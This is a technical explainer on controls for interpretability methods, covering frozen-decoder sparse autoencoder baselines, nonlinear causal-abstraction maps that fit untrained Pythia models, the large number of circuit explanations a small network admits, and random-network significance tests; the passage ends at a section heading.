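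RAVEL, the causal editing test, measures whether one fact about an entity can be changed without disturbing others. Given "Paris is in France", it copies some latent values from "Tokyo" into "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. In the abstract's comparison of 0.73 against 0.72, the 0.73 is the soft-frozen decoder's score.

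No single baseline matches full training on every measure. The soft-frozen decoder does well on auto-interpretability and editing, and the frozen decoder does well on one-latent probing. Picking the best baseline for each measure makes the baselines look closer to full training than any one of them is. Korznikov and colleagues advise researchers to compare each measure separately instead of giving a single pass or fail.

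### When a tie says little

On the causal editing test, the baselines match full training on Gemma's layer 19 and on Llama because editing barely works with any of the autoencoders. They all score close to 0.5, including the fully trained ones at 0.51 to 0.53. An edit with no effect would score about 0.5, because it would leave both the intended fact and the others unchanged.

On layer 12, where editing works, the frozen decoder achieves only about a quarter of the fully trained autoencoder's gain over 0.5, while the soft-frozen decoder achieves all of it. But RAVEL also trains a mask that selects which latents to copy. Zhou and colleagues found that training a mask can produce accurate behaviour even in a network with random weights, so part of the editing score may come from the mask.

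The one-latent probing result has a different weakness, which is that the test is noisy. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) evaluated one fixed SAE on the same layer of Gemma five times, changing only the random seed of the evaluation, and calculated that two single-run scores must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between the frozen decoder and full training is 0.029. Averaging three runs reduces the noise, but the fully trained autoencoder's score still had a standard deviation of 0.026 across runs. A tie may therefore mean that training the decoder didn't improve probing accuracy, or that the test is too noisy to detect the improvement.

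The gap also varies a lot between settings. For JumpReLU, in which each latent has its own learned threshold, one-latent accuracy on layer 12 was 0.704 with full training and 0.702 with the frozen decoder. On layer 19 it was 0.813 with full training and 0.736 with the best baseline.

Chanin recommends a variant of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. On the SAE he re-evaluated, differences as small as 0.004 were reliable when probing with one latent. Running the frozen baselines on that variant would help decide between the two interpretations of the tie. Two other measures in the same benchmark suite declined at one setting as an SAE trained, so at that setting they would rank an untrained autoencoder above a trained one.

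### How random the frozen parts are

A soft-frozen direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value has turned by about 37 degrees. If a latent starts at a right angle to a direction the language model uses, turning it that far straight towards that direction raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.6.

With 73,728 latents, some start slightly closer to any chosen target. In 2,304 dimensions, the best of that many uniformly random vectors typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with the target. A fully frozen decoder would stay at that value, but turning the vector 37 degrees toward the target raises the similarity to 0.67. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn a good deal about the directions it needs, although it can't do this for every target at once.

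Korznikov and colleagues argue that soft-frozen latents are very unlikely to align with meaningful features. They calculate that the probability that any latent can reach a given target direction is less than 10⁻³¹⁵. This bound is correct for an exact match, but it doesn't rule out a similarity of 0.67 to the target.

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes it easier for random directions to be useful. If nearly all the variation lay in 100 dimensions, the best of 73,728 random directions within those dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.4 with a chosen target. Drawing the frozen BatchTopK decoder's random vectors to match the activations' variation raised its explained variance from 0.430 to 0.570.

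Sparse probing then selects the most useful latent for each property. The team attributes much of the baselines' probing accuracy to the large number of latents, some of which will correlate with a given property by chance. Baek and colleagues found face units in a random AlexNet through a similar selection.

Auto-interpretability and sparse probing use only the latents' activations, which come from the encoder. Both decoder baselines leave the encoder free to learn, so high scores on these two measures don't rule out a great deal of learning. The frozen encoder is a more direct control for them. It achieves 62% of the fully trained autoencoder's gain over guessing in one-latent probing, and its auto-interpretability scores are much lower. Learning which activation patterns to respond to seems to improve both measures, though random patterns already do fairly well.

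The soft-frozen baseline was also meant to test whether ordinary SAEs barely move from their starting values. After 5% of training in one JumpReLU run, most decoder directions were still close to where they began, but explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end. After 10%, many directions had a similarity of about 0.8 with their starting values. This supports the idea that small adjustments account for most of the reconstruction quality. It doesn't show how far the directions had turned by the end of training, or whether the later changes made the latents more meaningful.

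### A test with known features

Nobody has a list of the true features of Gemma or Llama. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also built artificial activations from features they had chosen themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions fᵢ in 100 dimensions and generated each activation vector as

x = Σ bᵢ cᵢ fᵢ, summed over i from 1 to 3,200

where bᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is its strength. On average, 20 features were present at a time. In the constant-probability setting, all features were equally common. In the variable one, the commonest appeared in about one vector in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000, which is closer to what researchers see in language models.

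Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, the same numbers as in the data. A feature counted as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

| Design | Recovered, constant probability | Recovered, variable probability |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

In the constant setting, BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 features while explaining about 67% of the variance. In the variable setting, all four designs explained about 71%.

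A rough calculation shows how the wrong features can still give good reconstruction. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, all unrelated to the true features, the one closest to a given vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with it. Subtracting the vector's projection onto that direction removes about 0.34², or 11%, of its squared length. Repeating this on what remains leaves roughly a tenth of the squared length after 20 steps, so a careful choice among many wrong directions could explain around 90% of the variance. An ordinary SAE chooses its latents all at once and does less well, but it can also combine wrong directions.

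Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, found this in practice on a larger artificial dataset. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and some occur only when another feature is present. An SAE that picks latents one at a time, as in the calculation above, improved its reconstruction without learning the true features.

TopK succeeded in the constant setting, so at least some SAEs can recover features from such data. TopK keeps exactly 20 latents for every input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the stricter limit allows fewer alternative solutions. They also found that TopK with frozen parts stays competitive with fully trained TopK on Gemma, so TopK's success on artificial data does not make its scores on real activations more trustworthy.

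Recovery was low in the variable setting partly because most features occur rarely, and the SAEs recovered almost only common ones. If they had recovered exactly the most common 8% of features, they would have covered about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% would have covered nearly 99%. An SAE can therefore miss most features and still cover much of what happens in the data, but it is likely to miss a feature that matters to a safety researcher because it is rare.

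The ranking of designs isn't settled either. When the team ran the same four designs on the data from *SynthSAEBench*, TopK again recovered features best and Matryoshka worst, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, using a different recovery measure, rank Matryoshka first among the designs they tested. They also recommend 4,096 latents for the 16,384 features, because they expect a language model to have more features than any SAE has latents. In the team's runs on this dataset, designs with better reconstruction mostly recovered more features too. Reconstruction may be a reasonable way to compare some designs, even though a value of 70% or 80% is weak evidence on its own of how many features an SAE has found.

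### From a verdict on SAEs to a verdict on metrics

An earlier abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that SAEs in their current state do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. The revised abstract, listed by the machine learning conference ICML, concludes that current metrics are not enough to show that SAEs have learned meaningful features. It also specifies that three of the four designs failed on artificial data. The earlier version reported the success of the fourth, TopK, only in an appendix.

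The evidence supports the revised conclusion better, because the larger gaps in reconstruction and five-latent probing suggest that the fully trained autoencoders learned something, though not necessarily the model's true features.

### Randomizing the tool or the model

A frozen baseline tests what training the autoencoder adds when the language model stays the same. Heap and colleagues' comparison of trained and random language models doesn't test this, because they trained the autoencoder normally on both. Similar scores on the two models therefore don't show whether learned decoder directions were necessary for either.

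Freezing part of the autoencoder can't show whether the structure it finds depends on the language model's training. Suppose a frozen encoder on Gemma has a latent that responds to the names of sports teams. Gemma may have learned to represent those names similarly, so that even a random combination of activations picks them out together. Or the latent may respond to a few tokens that often occur in team names, which a random model would also represent distinctly. Running the same frozen encoder on a randomized Gemma would help distinguish these explanations.

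## Circuits and causal explanations fitted to random networks

Probes and sparse autoencoders can find information in a network's activations that the network never uses. Causal methods address this problem by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as a proposed explanation predicts. If the method is flexible enough, some untrained networks pass this check almost perfectly, though they should fail because their output has nothing to do with the task.

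### Swapping values between two runs

An explanation in this research is usually a small algorithm with a few intermediate values. Researchers call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network if the network has internal states that correspond to those values and respond to changes in the same way.

A common test case is the hierarchical equality task. The input is two pairs of objects, and the correct answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (L), whether the second pair matches (R), and then whether L and R are the same.

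An interchange intervention tests whether the network has an internal value that behaves like L. The test needs two inputs, a base and a source. With letters standing for the objects, the algorithm gives these results:

| Run | Objects | L | R | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | A A B C | true | false | false |
| Source input | D E F F | false | true | false |
| Base input with L from the source | A A B C | false | false | true |

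To do the same in the network, a researcher runs it on the source input and records the activations that supposedly hold L. The researcher then runs the network on the base input, replaces the same activations with the recorded ones, and computes the remaining layers. The network's output matches the algorithm's if it is "true". This would be good evidence, because a network that gave the correct answer to either input would output "false".

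Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. In the equality-task tests described here, "true" and "false" are equally common, so guessing gives about 50%.

The researcher also has to know which activations hold L. A network may spread L over many units that also carry other information, so replacing a few whole units would not work. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search for this situation. It uses a reversible function φ, the alignment map, to turn the activation vector h into another vector of the same length. The researcher reserves some entries of the new vector for L and some for R. A swap then produces the activations

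h′ = φ⁻¹(L entries of φ(h_source), all other entries of φ(h_base))

The network's weights stay frozen while gradient descent adjusts φ to make the network's output after a swap match the algorithm's output as often as possible. The researcher then measures IIA on held-out swaps. In the original method, φ is a linear map that rotates or reflects the activation space, so L corresponds to a set of directions.

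### A theorem about unrestricted maps

The definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task fits any network under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
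2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that leads to it.
4. The network has enough layers and units to give every intermediate value its own place in the right order, with a spare unit in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof relies on how much information a single real number can hold. For example, the digits after a decimal point can encode a whole text. The map φ can therefore store the complete input in every entry of its output, including the spare ones.

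When a swap replaces the entry for L, φ⁻¹ receives a record of the source input in that entry and a record of the base input in the others. From these records it can run the whole algorithm, including the swap, and compute the required answer. By the third assumption, some activation vector makes the remaining layers output this answer. There are uncountably many such vectors but only countably many swaps, so φ⁻¹ can return a different one for each swap, which keeps φ reversible. The algorithm runs entirely inside the map, and the network only has to turn a suitable vector into an output.

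The fifth assumption covers runs without a swap. In those runs φ⁻¹ undoes φ, so the network's output is unchanged, and no choice of map can correct it if it is wrong. The theorem therefore does not apply to an untrained network that fails the task.

An untrained network can still get a high IIA because IIA measures accuracy only on runs with a swap. A swap between two different inputs usually gives φ⁻¹ a combination of entries that no ordinary input produces, and the map can send that combination to any unused vector. Experiments are needed to show whether gradient descent can find such a map.

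### Untrained networks with high scores

Sutter and colleagues first tested a small network, with three hidden layers of 16 units, on the equality task. Each object was a list of four numbers. After training, the network answered more than 99% of ordinary inputs correctly. The researchers compared three kinds of alignment map. The identity map leaves the activations unchanged, so the search can only pick individual units. The linear map is the original one. The nonlinear map is a reversible neural network of up to ten layers.

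On the trained network, the identity map generally did worst. With the linear map, IIA for L and R fell substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that the two values are mainly available in the earlier layers. The nonlinear map reached almost perfect scores in all three layers, so this difference disappeared.

They then aligned the same algorithm with the network before training. In the first layer, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% in the best of five runs, more than 60% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Simpler maps gradually scored higher as training went on.

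The results were more extreme for language models. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters on indirect object identification, in which the model should continue a text such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate value, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. It outputs the second name for ABAB and the first for ABBA. Swapping in this value from another sentence should make the model choose the other name if the two sentences have different patterns.

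Sutter and colleagues found near-perfect alignments for untrained models of all four sizes when they intervened in the middle layer. The two smaller models never learn the task, even with full training, and they were harder to align after training than before. The team suggests that the small models' activations may come to point in similar directions late in training, which would make it harder to extract the necessary information with φ.

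The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA at every stage, so its score doesn't show when the model learned the task. A four-layer map did nearly as well, except for a dip at step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training. The linear map had near-perfect IIA only for the fully trained model, and its score roughly followed the model's accuracy.

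Even the complex maps did not always fit. The team found no good alignment for one of five training seeds of the largest model, which they attribute to poorly tuned training of the map. For the untrained 31-million-parameter model, the map's loss hardly changed for thousands of steps and then dropped suddenly.

### New names and new vectors

Testing such a map on new inputs may expose it. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences, so Sutter and colleagues repeated it on the largest model with separate sets of names for training and testing. They could no longer align the untrained model, even with the nonlinear map. For the trained model, the nonlinear map still scored perfectly and the linear map reasonably well.

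A likely reason is that the map has to learn activations that make the untrained layers assign a higher probability to a particular name. Learning them for "Juana" does not help with a name that never appeared in training. The trained model can already copy a name from earlier in the sentence, so the map only needs to change which name it copies.

But testing on new inputs can catch a map that has memorized its training data, but not one that has learned the algorithm itself. In the equality task, the test objects were new lists of random numbers, and the untrained network's IIA was still above 80%. The output has only two possible values, and a map can learn a general rule for whether two lists match. Such a map will work on new lists even though the network never learned the rule.

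The nonlinear map failed to fit one algorithm on the trained network, although the theorem should have allowed a fit. This algorithm copies the first object into an intermediate value and computes the answer from that. Its IIA stayed near 50%. The map fitted more than 99% of the training swaps when there were only 1,000, but no more than 55% when there were 1.28 million.

The network still held the information, since no two of 1.28 million inputs had the same activations, but training had pushed inputs with the same answer very close together. In the third layer, the closest inputs with the same answer were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.09 for inputs with different answers. A perfect map can therefore exist but be unlearnable in practice, because it would need extreme precision to recover which object had come first.

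### Why linear maps largely escape

With a linear map, a swap has a simple form. If P is the projection onto the directions reserved for L, then

h′ = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

The swap can only combine part of one activation vector with part of another. The result is easiest to understand in the first layer of the equality network, which multiplies the 16 input numbers by a 16×16 matrix. Such a matrix is almost always invertible, so the combined vector h′ equals the activations for some other input x′, which is a fixed linear mixture of the base and source inputs. Ideally, the first two objects in x′ differ by as much as they do in the source, and the last two by as much as they do in the base. The rest of the network still has to compute whether the pairs match, which only a trained network can do.

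A nonlinear map also produces the activations of some input x′, but x′ can be any input. The map can compute the correct answer from the base and source inputs, then produce the activations of an x′ for which the untrained network happens to give that answer.

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether the maps could identify the right algorithm when they knew what it was. They used a task with three pairs of objects and two algorithms that always give the same output. If a, b and c record whether each pair matches, the algorithms are

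And-Or-And: (a and b) or (b and c)

And-Or: b and (a or c)

The team trained one network to represent the intermediate values of And-Or-And in its second layer, and another to represent those of And-Or. The approximate IIA in that layer was:

| Network trained to use | Algorithm tested | Linear map | Nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | And-Or-And | 100% | 100% |
| And-Or-And | And-Or | 75% | nearly 100% |
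| And-Or | And-Or | 100% | 100% |
| And-Or | And-Or-And | 65% | 100% |

The linear map identifies the algorithm that each network learned, while the nonlinear map fits both algorithms. The training procedure put the intermediate values in separate groups of units, which made these networks well suited to the linear map. A linear map may miss a value that a network stores nonlinearly, which would make a low score a false negative.

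Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who use a linear map must assume something about how the network stores information, but without such an assumption they can learn little about the network from a high score. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the relevant features are linear. Otherwise, they expect researchers to face a trade-off between the map's accuracy and its complexity, similar to the one in the debate on probe capacity.

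At some points in Pythia's training, even the linear map's IIA was higher than the model's own accuracy, which the team takes as a sign that the map may be learning some of the task. A linear map can have many adjustable numbers in a large model. The 410-million-parameter Pythia has 1,024 activations per token, and the experiments reserved half of these dimensions for the swapped value. Choosing a 512-dimensional subspace of a 1,024-dimensional space involves 512 × 512, or 262,144, adjustable numbers.

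Earlier work in this field had already used random models as a control. Sutter and colleagues cite two papers from 2024 in which causal methods sometimes scored above chance on them: Geiger and colleagues' paper on distributed alignment search, and *CausalGym*, by Aryaman Arora, Dan Jurafsky and Christopher Potts. *CausalGym* also adapted Hewitt and Liang's random-label control to causal methods. The 2025 results go further by showing that the score on a random model can be nearly perfect when the map is complex enough.

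In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues made a related criticism of distributed alignment search. They argued that a swap can produce the expected output by activating a normally dormant pathway, which gives a misleading picture of how the model works. Developers of the method, including Zhengxuan Wu and Geiger, defended it in 2024. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), Wu and colleagues argued in part that the method's explanations still let researchers predict and control what the model does.

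That is a reasonable standard for a trained model, but the fit to untrained Pythia only partly meets it. The map controls which name the model prefers after a swap, but it fails with new names. It also gives no information about how the untrained model behaves without a swap.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues asked whether a network has only one explanation that meets the usual criteria. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively, including one with two hidden layers of three units that had learned XOR.

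They first tested every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then tried to label each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, by finding a threshold that divides its activations into 0 and 1. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid labellings each, or about 45,500 in total.

They also searched in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for units that could hold its intermediate values. They used interchange interventions to test two algorithms for XOR. Across the two, they found 159 ways to assign intermediate values to units that gave perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), with at least one for each algorithm.

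These totals overstate how many substantially different explanations there are. For another XOR network, the paper lists all the algorithms that fit, four out of 56 candidates. Two of them are

(A or B) and not (A and B)

not ((A and B) or not (A or B))

By De Morgan's laws, these are the same formula with the intermediate values negated. They use the same units, but a unit value labelled 1 in one formula is labelled 0 in the other. The other two algorithms form a similar pair, with an unnecessary second check of "A or B". If relabelled versions count as the same algorithm, two algorithms remain.

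The gate labellings also include near-duplicates. The paper lists 24 labellings for one circuit, but they use only six different sets of thresholds. Labellings with the same thresholds give every unit the same value on all four inputs. They differ only in how a gate would treat combinations of values that never occur on those inputs.

Some ambiguity remains after this pruning. Either of two units in the network can serve as the place for "A or B", and there are still six ways to divide a circuit's activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes much of this ambiguity to overdetermination, in which several mechanisms inside a network are each sufficient for the same behaviour. The paper recommends more targeted interventions to distinguish these mechanisms. For example, forcing one of the missing combinations of gate values could separate labellings that agree on ordinary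 inputs.

The number of explanations grew quickly as Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five. Among networks with at least one explanation, the median number of circuit labellings rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search left out the densest circuits. The median number of algorithm placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit labelling, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement.

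Preferring the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because the network had fewer spare units, but the decline stopped at about four gates.

The team trained a somewhat larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. An exhaustive search is impossible in large networks, so they searched only the last few layers, which had three units each. They found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the output of those layers. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could be combined with each of these, so the full network has either no valid circuits or at least 3,209.

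They also examined randomly initialized networks that happened to implement a logic gate, and found that these too had multiple explanations. A random network can implement a gate by chance because two binary inputs have only four combinations. If the output is rounded to 0 or 1, every network matches one of 16 truth tables.

### Tests for published circuits

Researchers can't list every circuit in a large language model, but they can test one that someone has already proposed. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three common expectations about circuits into statistical tests. A circuit should preserve the model's behaviour, the behaviour should be localized in the circuit, and the circuit should be minimal.

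The criteria are more useful together than separately. A circuit that contains nearly the whole model will preserve nearly all its behaviour, so a good score for preserving behaviour means little on its own. The minimality criterion makes it harder for a circuit to pass by including more components, and the localization criterion tests whether the rest of the model could also produce the behaviour.

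Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits from earlier research. The synthetic circuits, which their designers had built into the model by hand, matched the ideal properties. The circuits that researchers had discovered in transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

Unlike an untrained network, which serves as a negative control, the synthetic circuits show that the tests can recognize a circuit that is known to exist. A poor result for a discovered circuit is therefore less likely to be caused by a flaw in the tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes these tests as the closest existing version of the testing it recommends, which uses a randomized network as the null model.

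### Whether the network can do the task

A circuit's score usually depends on whether it reproduces the full model's output, correct or not. Méloux and colleagues define circuit error as the share of inputs on which the circuit and the model disagree. An untrained language model can therefore have a circuit with zero error that accurately explains how the model produces a meaningless answer. Describing that circuit as a mechanism for identifying indirect objects would be a mistake.

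The random networks that implement a logic gate are different because they do compute the gate, so an explanation of how they compute it can be true even though training played no part. An explanation can also be true of Zhong and Andreas's transformers with frozen layers, where trained embeddings let random attention heads retrieve the right item. In both cases, the circuit explains something the network can do, and the open questions are whether another circuit explains it equally well and what training contributed.

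Untrained Pythia can't identify indirect objects, so the algorithm has no successful behaviour to explain. The high IIA comes from the trained map added to the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites both this result and the random logic gates as examples of explanations for random networks, but only the Pythia result shows a causal method fitting an algorithm to a network that cannot perform the task.

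The network's accuracy without any swap is enough to tell these cases apart, and Sutter and colleagues report it alongside IIA. Méloux and colleagues average IIA over all pairs of inputs, including those where the base and the source are the same and the swap therefore changes nothing. A perfect score thus requires the network to solve the task. XOR has four possible inputs, so a quarter of all pairs are of this kind and a failure would be obvious. With 10,000 possible inputs, the share is 0.01%, and a network that fails all of these pairs could still score 99.99%.

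## Controls that separate input statistics from learned computation

In a fully random network, neither the layers nor the embeddings are trained, and the overall size of the weights may also differ from that of a trained network. If the trained network scores higher, any of these differences could be the reason. Researchers therefore use several null models that each remove something different.

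### What each null model removes

Heap and colleagues applied the first four null models in this table to Pythia, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends the next four. The last row covers baselines that do not use the network.

| Null model | Preserves | Destroys | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh initialization | Architecture, identity and order of tokens | Everything learned, including the embeddings and the size of the weights | Training produced the finding |
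| Norm-matched re-randomization | The same, plus the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix | The learned arrangement of the weights | The finding depends on more than the size of the weights |
| Random layers under trained embeddings | What the embeddings learned | What the layers learned | The layers added something to the embeddings |
| Inconsistent random embeddings | The trained layers | The link between a token and its vector | The finding depends on the text |
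| Re-initialization of one block | All other trained weights | What that block learned | That block contributes to the finding |
| Random rotation of activations | Distances, angles and everything a linear probe can read | Alignment with individual units | Individual units are meaningful |
| Shuffled labels | The network, its activations and the label frequencies | The link between inputs and labels | The method found more than a chance fit |
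| Partly trained checkpoint | What the network had learned by then | The effects of later training | Later training produced the finding |
| Input-only baseline | Token identities, word counts or static embeddings | Everything the network computes | The finding requires the network's activations |

The right null model depends on the method as well as the claim. A random rotation multiplies every activation vector h by the same random orthogonal matrix R. A linear probe with weights w can give exactly the same output on the rotated activations if its weights rotate too, because

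(Rw) · (Rh) = w · h

Rotation can't lower a linear probe's score, so it is useless as a control for linear probes. It works well as a control for claims about a single unit, such as a face unit, because it shows whether a random mixture of units would look equally selective.

Re-initializing one block gives the later blocks activations unlike any they received in training. A finding in those later blocks may then disappear because they no longer work properly, even if the re-initialized block had not produced it.

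Shuffling labels item by item gives different occurrences of "cat" different labels, so a probe can only guess on held-out text. Hewitt and Liang's control task is a more demanding control because a probe can pass it by memorizing each word's label.

Input-only baselines also differ in how much training goes into them. A classifier on word counts has learned only from the probe's own training data. Static embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence, usually come from training on a large amount of text. A network that fails to beat static embeddings may still have learned a lot, but the result doesn't show that it learned to use context.

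### A significance test with random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper first posted in December 2025, argues that researchers should treat explanations of networks as statistical estimates. It distinguishes four ways in which they go wrong:

- Estimation error: the result changes with the sample or the random seed, or comes from running many tests without a correction.
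- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Mismatch between measurement and claim: a probe can read a property, for example, and the researcher reports that the network computes it.

The paper's random BERT example involves two of these. The uncorrected correlations with sentiment are estimation errors, and treating the probe's success as evidence that BERT computes sentiment would be a mismatch.

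For mismatches of this kind, the paper proposes a test against random networks. The researcher runs a method on the trained network and records a score, such as probe accuracy. They then draw B random networks, repeat the whole analysis on each, and calculate

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1)

If the trained network's score came from the same distribution as the random networks' scores, it would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores, so it would come first with probability 1/(B + 1). Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator counts the observed score itself, which keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen threshold for any B. The smallest possible p is 1/21 (about 0.048) with 20 random networks and 1/101 (about 0.0099) with 100.

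Researchers usually test several layers, which raises the chance of a false positive, as in the salmon study. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so 12 layers would require a p-value of at most 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, and at least 239 random networks. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network needs fewer random networks because it is a single test.

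The test doesn't help with non-identifiability, as a small example in the paper's appendix shows. An input X is 0 or 1, two units A and B both copy it, and the output is "A or B". Setting either unit to 0 leaves the output unchanged, so a circuit containing only A explains the behaviour perfectly, and so does a circuit containing only B. Both would look equally good against any random network, and preferring small circuits doesn't distinguish them because they are the same size.

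An intervention separates the circuits. If a researcher forces A to 1, the model outputs 1 whatever the input. This change doesn't affect the circuit containing only B, which wrongly predicts 0 when X is 0. With interventions on both units, only the circuit containing A and B fits. When a method is flexible enough to fit too many explanations, the paper instead recommends narrowing the set of permitted explanations.

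### Results for BERT and Pythia

The same paper applies its test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each.

The first task was to predict the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences from BERT's averaged activations. Every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks. The trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, so a test with 1,000 sentences may have lacked the power to detect it. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, but its wide margin over guessing was weak evidence that it had.

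On the second task, labeling parts of speech in 500 sentences, only BERT's middle layers scored significantly above the random networks. The effects were much smaller than when the baseline was always guessing the most common label.

In the third task, linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations for their names in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. The null models kept the trained embeddings but had random layers after them. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates (R² ≈ 0.45), and this fell to about 38% after the random layers. By the final layers, probes on the trained model performed about 25 standard deviations better than those on the random models. The paper takes this as confirmation that the model learns to encode space beyond what its embeddings contain.

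The trained model must also beat its own embeddings to show that its layers added spatial information in a readable form. Random layers make the embeddings harder to read, so a model whose layers passed the embeddings on unchanged would still score 0.45 and beat a null of 0.38. Random networks of the same design get very similar scores, so even a small difference in R² can be many standard deviations. The 25 standard deviations therefore do not measure how much spatial information the layers added.

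### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A probe predicts whether a sentence is a question. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50, while the probe averages 0.86 on 100 random networks and reaches 0.92 on the trained network.

Suppose the random networks' scores have a standard deviation of 0.01 and none reaches 0.92. Then p = 1/101, or about 0.0099, and the trained network is six standard deviations above the null. If instead the standard deviation is 0.04 and seven random networks reach 0.92, then p = 8/101, or about 0.079, which is not significant at the usual threshold. The average scores are the same in both cases, so p alone is a poor measure of the effect's size.

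The effect can be expressed in several ways:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Trained network over guessing | 42 points |
| Random networks over guessing | 36 points |
| Trained network over random networks | 6 points |
| Share of the random networks' errors that the trained network avoids | 43% |

With the smaller standard deviation, the researcher can claim that this probe, with this amount of data, reads the property about six points more accurately from the trained network than from random networks of the same design. The researcher cannot present all 42 points as evidence of learning. Attributing 36 of them to the input would also be wrong, because the trained network may have discarded the cues that the random networks preserve and replaced them with others.

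The claim also covers only one trained network. Another training run might have scored 0.89, and the random networks' scores don't measure variation between training runs. The result doesn't show that the network uses the property either, because testing that would require an intervention.

An input-only baseline could shrink the effect further. If a classifier on word counts reached 0.91, the trained network's advantage over it would be only one point, compared with six points over random networks. The trained network should be compared with the strongest simple baseline, which need not be a neural network.

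### When a null misleads

A random network can be too weak a baseline because its weights have the wrong scale. If the outputs of a transformer's layers are small, the residual stream stays close to the embeddings, but large outputs can make the embeddings a negligible part of it. In the worked example, a badly scaled random network might score only 0.70. The trained network's margin would then be 22 points, even though the trained network had not changed.

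In Pythia, Heap and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder results on the trained model were closer to those on norm-matched random versions than to those on the model at initialization, especially for larger models. They suspect this is because training greatly changed the size of the weights. Norm matching corrects the overall size, but a trained matrix may still amplify a few directions strongly, whereas a random matrix with the same variance spreads its effect more evenly. It is therefore safer to report results for several random versions and compare the trained model with the best of them.

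A null can also be too strict a baseline when training removes information. Learning to translate made words harder for a probe to identify from Conneau and colleagues' encoder, although it improved most of the other scores. Equal scores for a trained network and the null are also ambiguous, because training may remove some cues and add others that are equally useful to the probe.

Some scores are meaningful only for a trained model. One common measure for sparse autoencoders is how much worse the language model predicts text when a layer's activations are replaced with the autoencoder's reconstruction. Heap and colleagues point out that this measure is not meaningful for a random model, which predicts text very badly with or without the replacement.

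### False finding or true description

A method's finding on a random network can be correct. For example, if a latent in a random transformer is active only on the word "the", it is correct to explain the latent as active on that word. Other findings are errors, such as the salmon's active voxels and the alignment of untrained Pythia with an algorithm for a task the model cannot do.

Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity is spread across different tokens. For each latent, they took the passages with the strongest activity and calculated the share of activity on each distinct token. The entropy of these shares is 0 bits if all the activity falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. In trained models the entropy rose with depth, while in random models it was generally lower and did not rise with depth. The random models' latents tended to respond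 to one token or a few, which makes them easy to explain and predict.

A high auto-interpretability score on a random model can be accurate, but that kind of score isn't evidence that the autoencoder found abstract concepts or learned computation. A random network has a mechanism for keeping tokens distinct but none for recognizing irony, so it is a "dead salmon" (a subject in which any positive finding must be false) for claims about irony but not for claims about distinguishing tokens.

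Entropy is only a rough measure of abstraction. Latents that represent abstract features can have high entropy, but so can latents that respond to many unrelated tokens. The control with inconsistent embeddings had consistently high entropy without representing anything abstract. Entropy is therefore informative only alongside a score on which such a control does poorly.

### Giving the autoencoder a table of tokens

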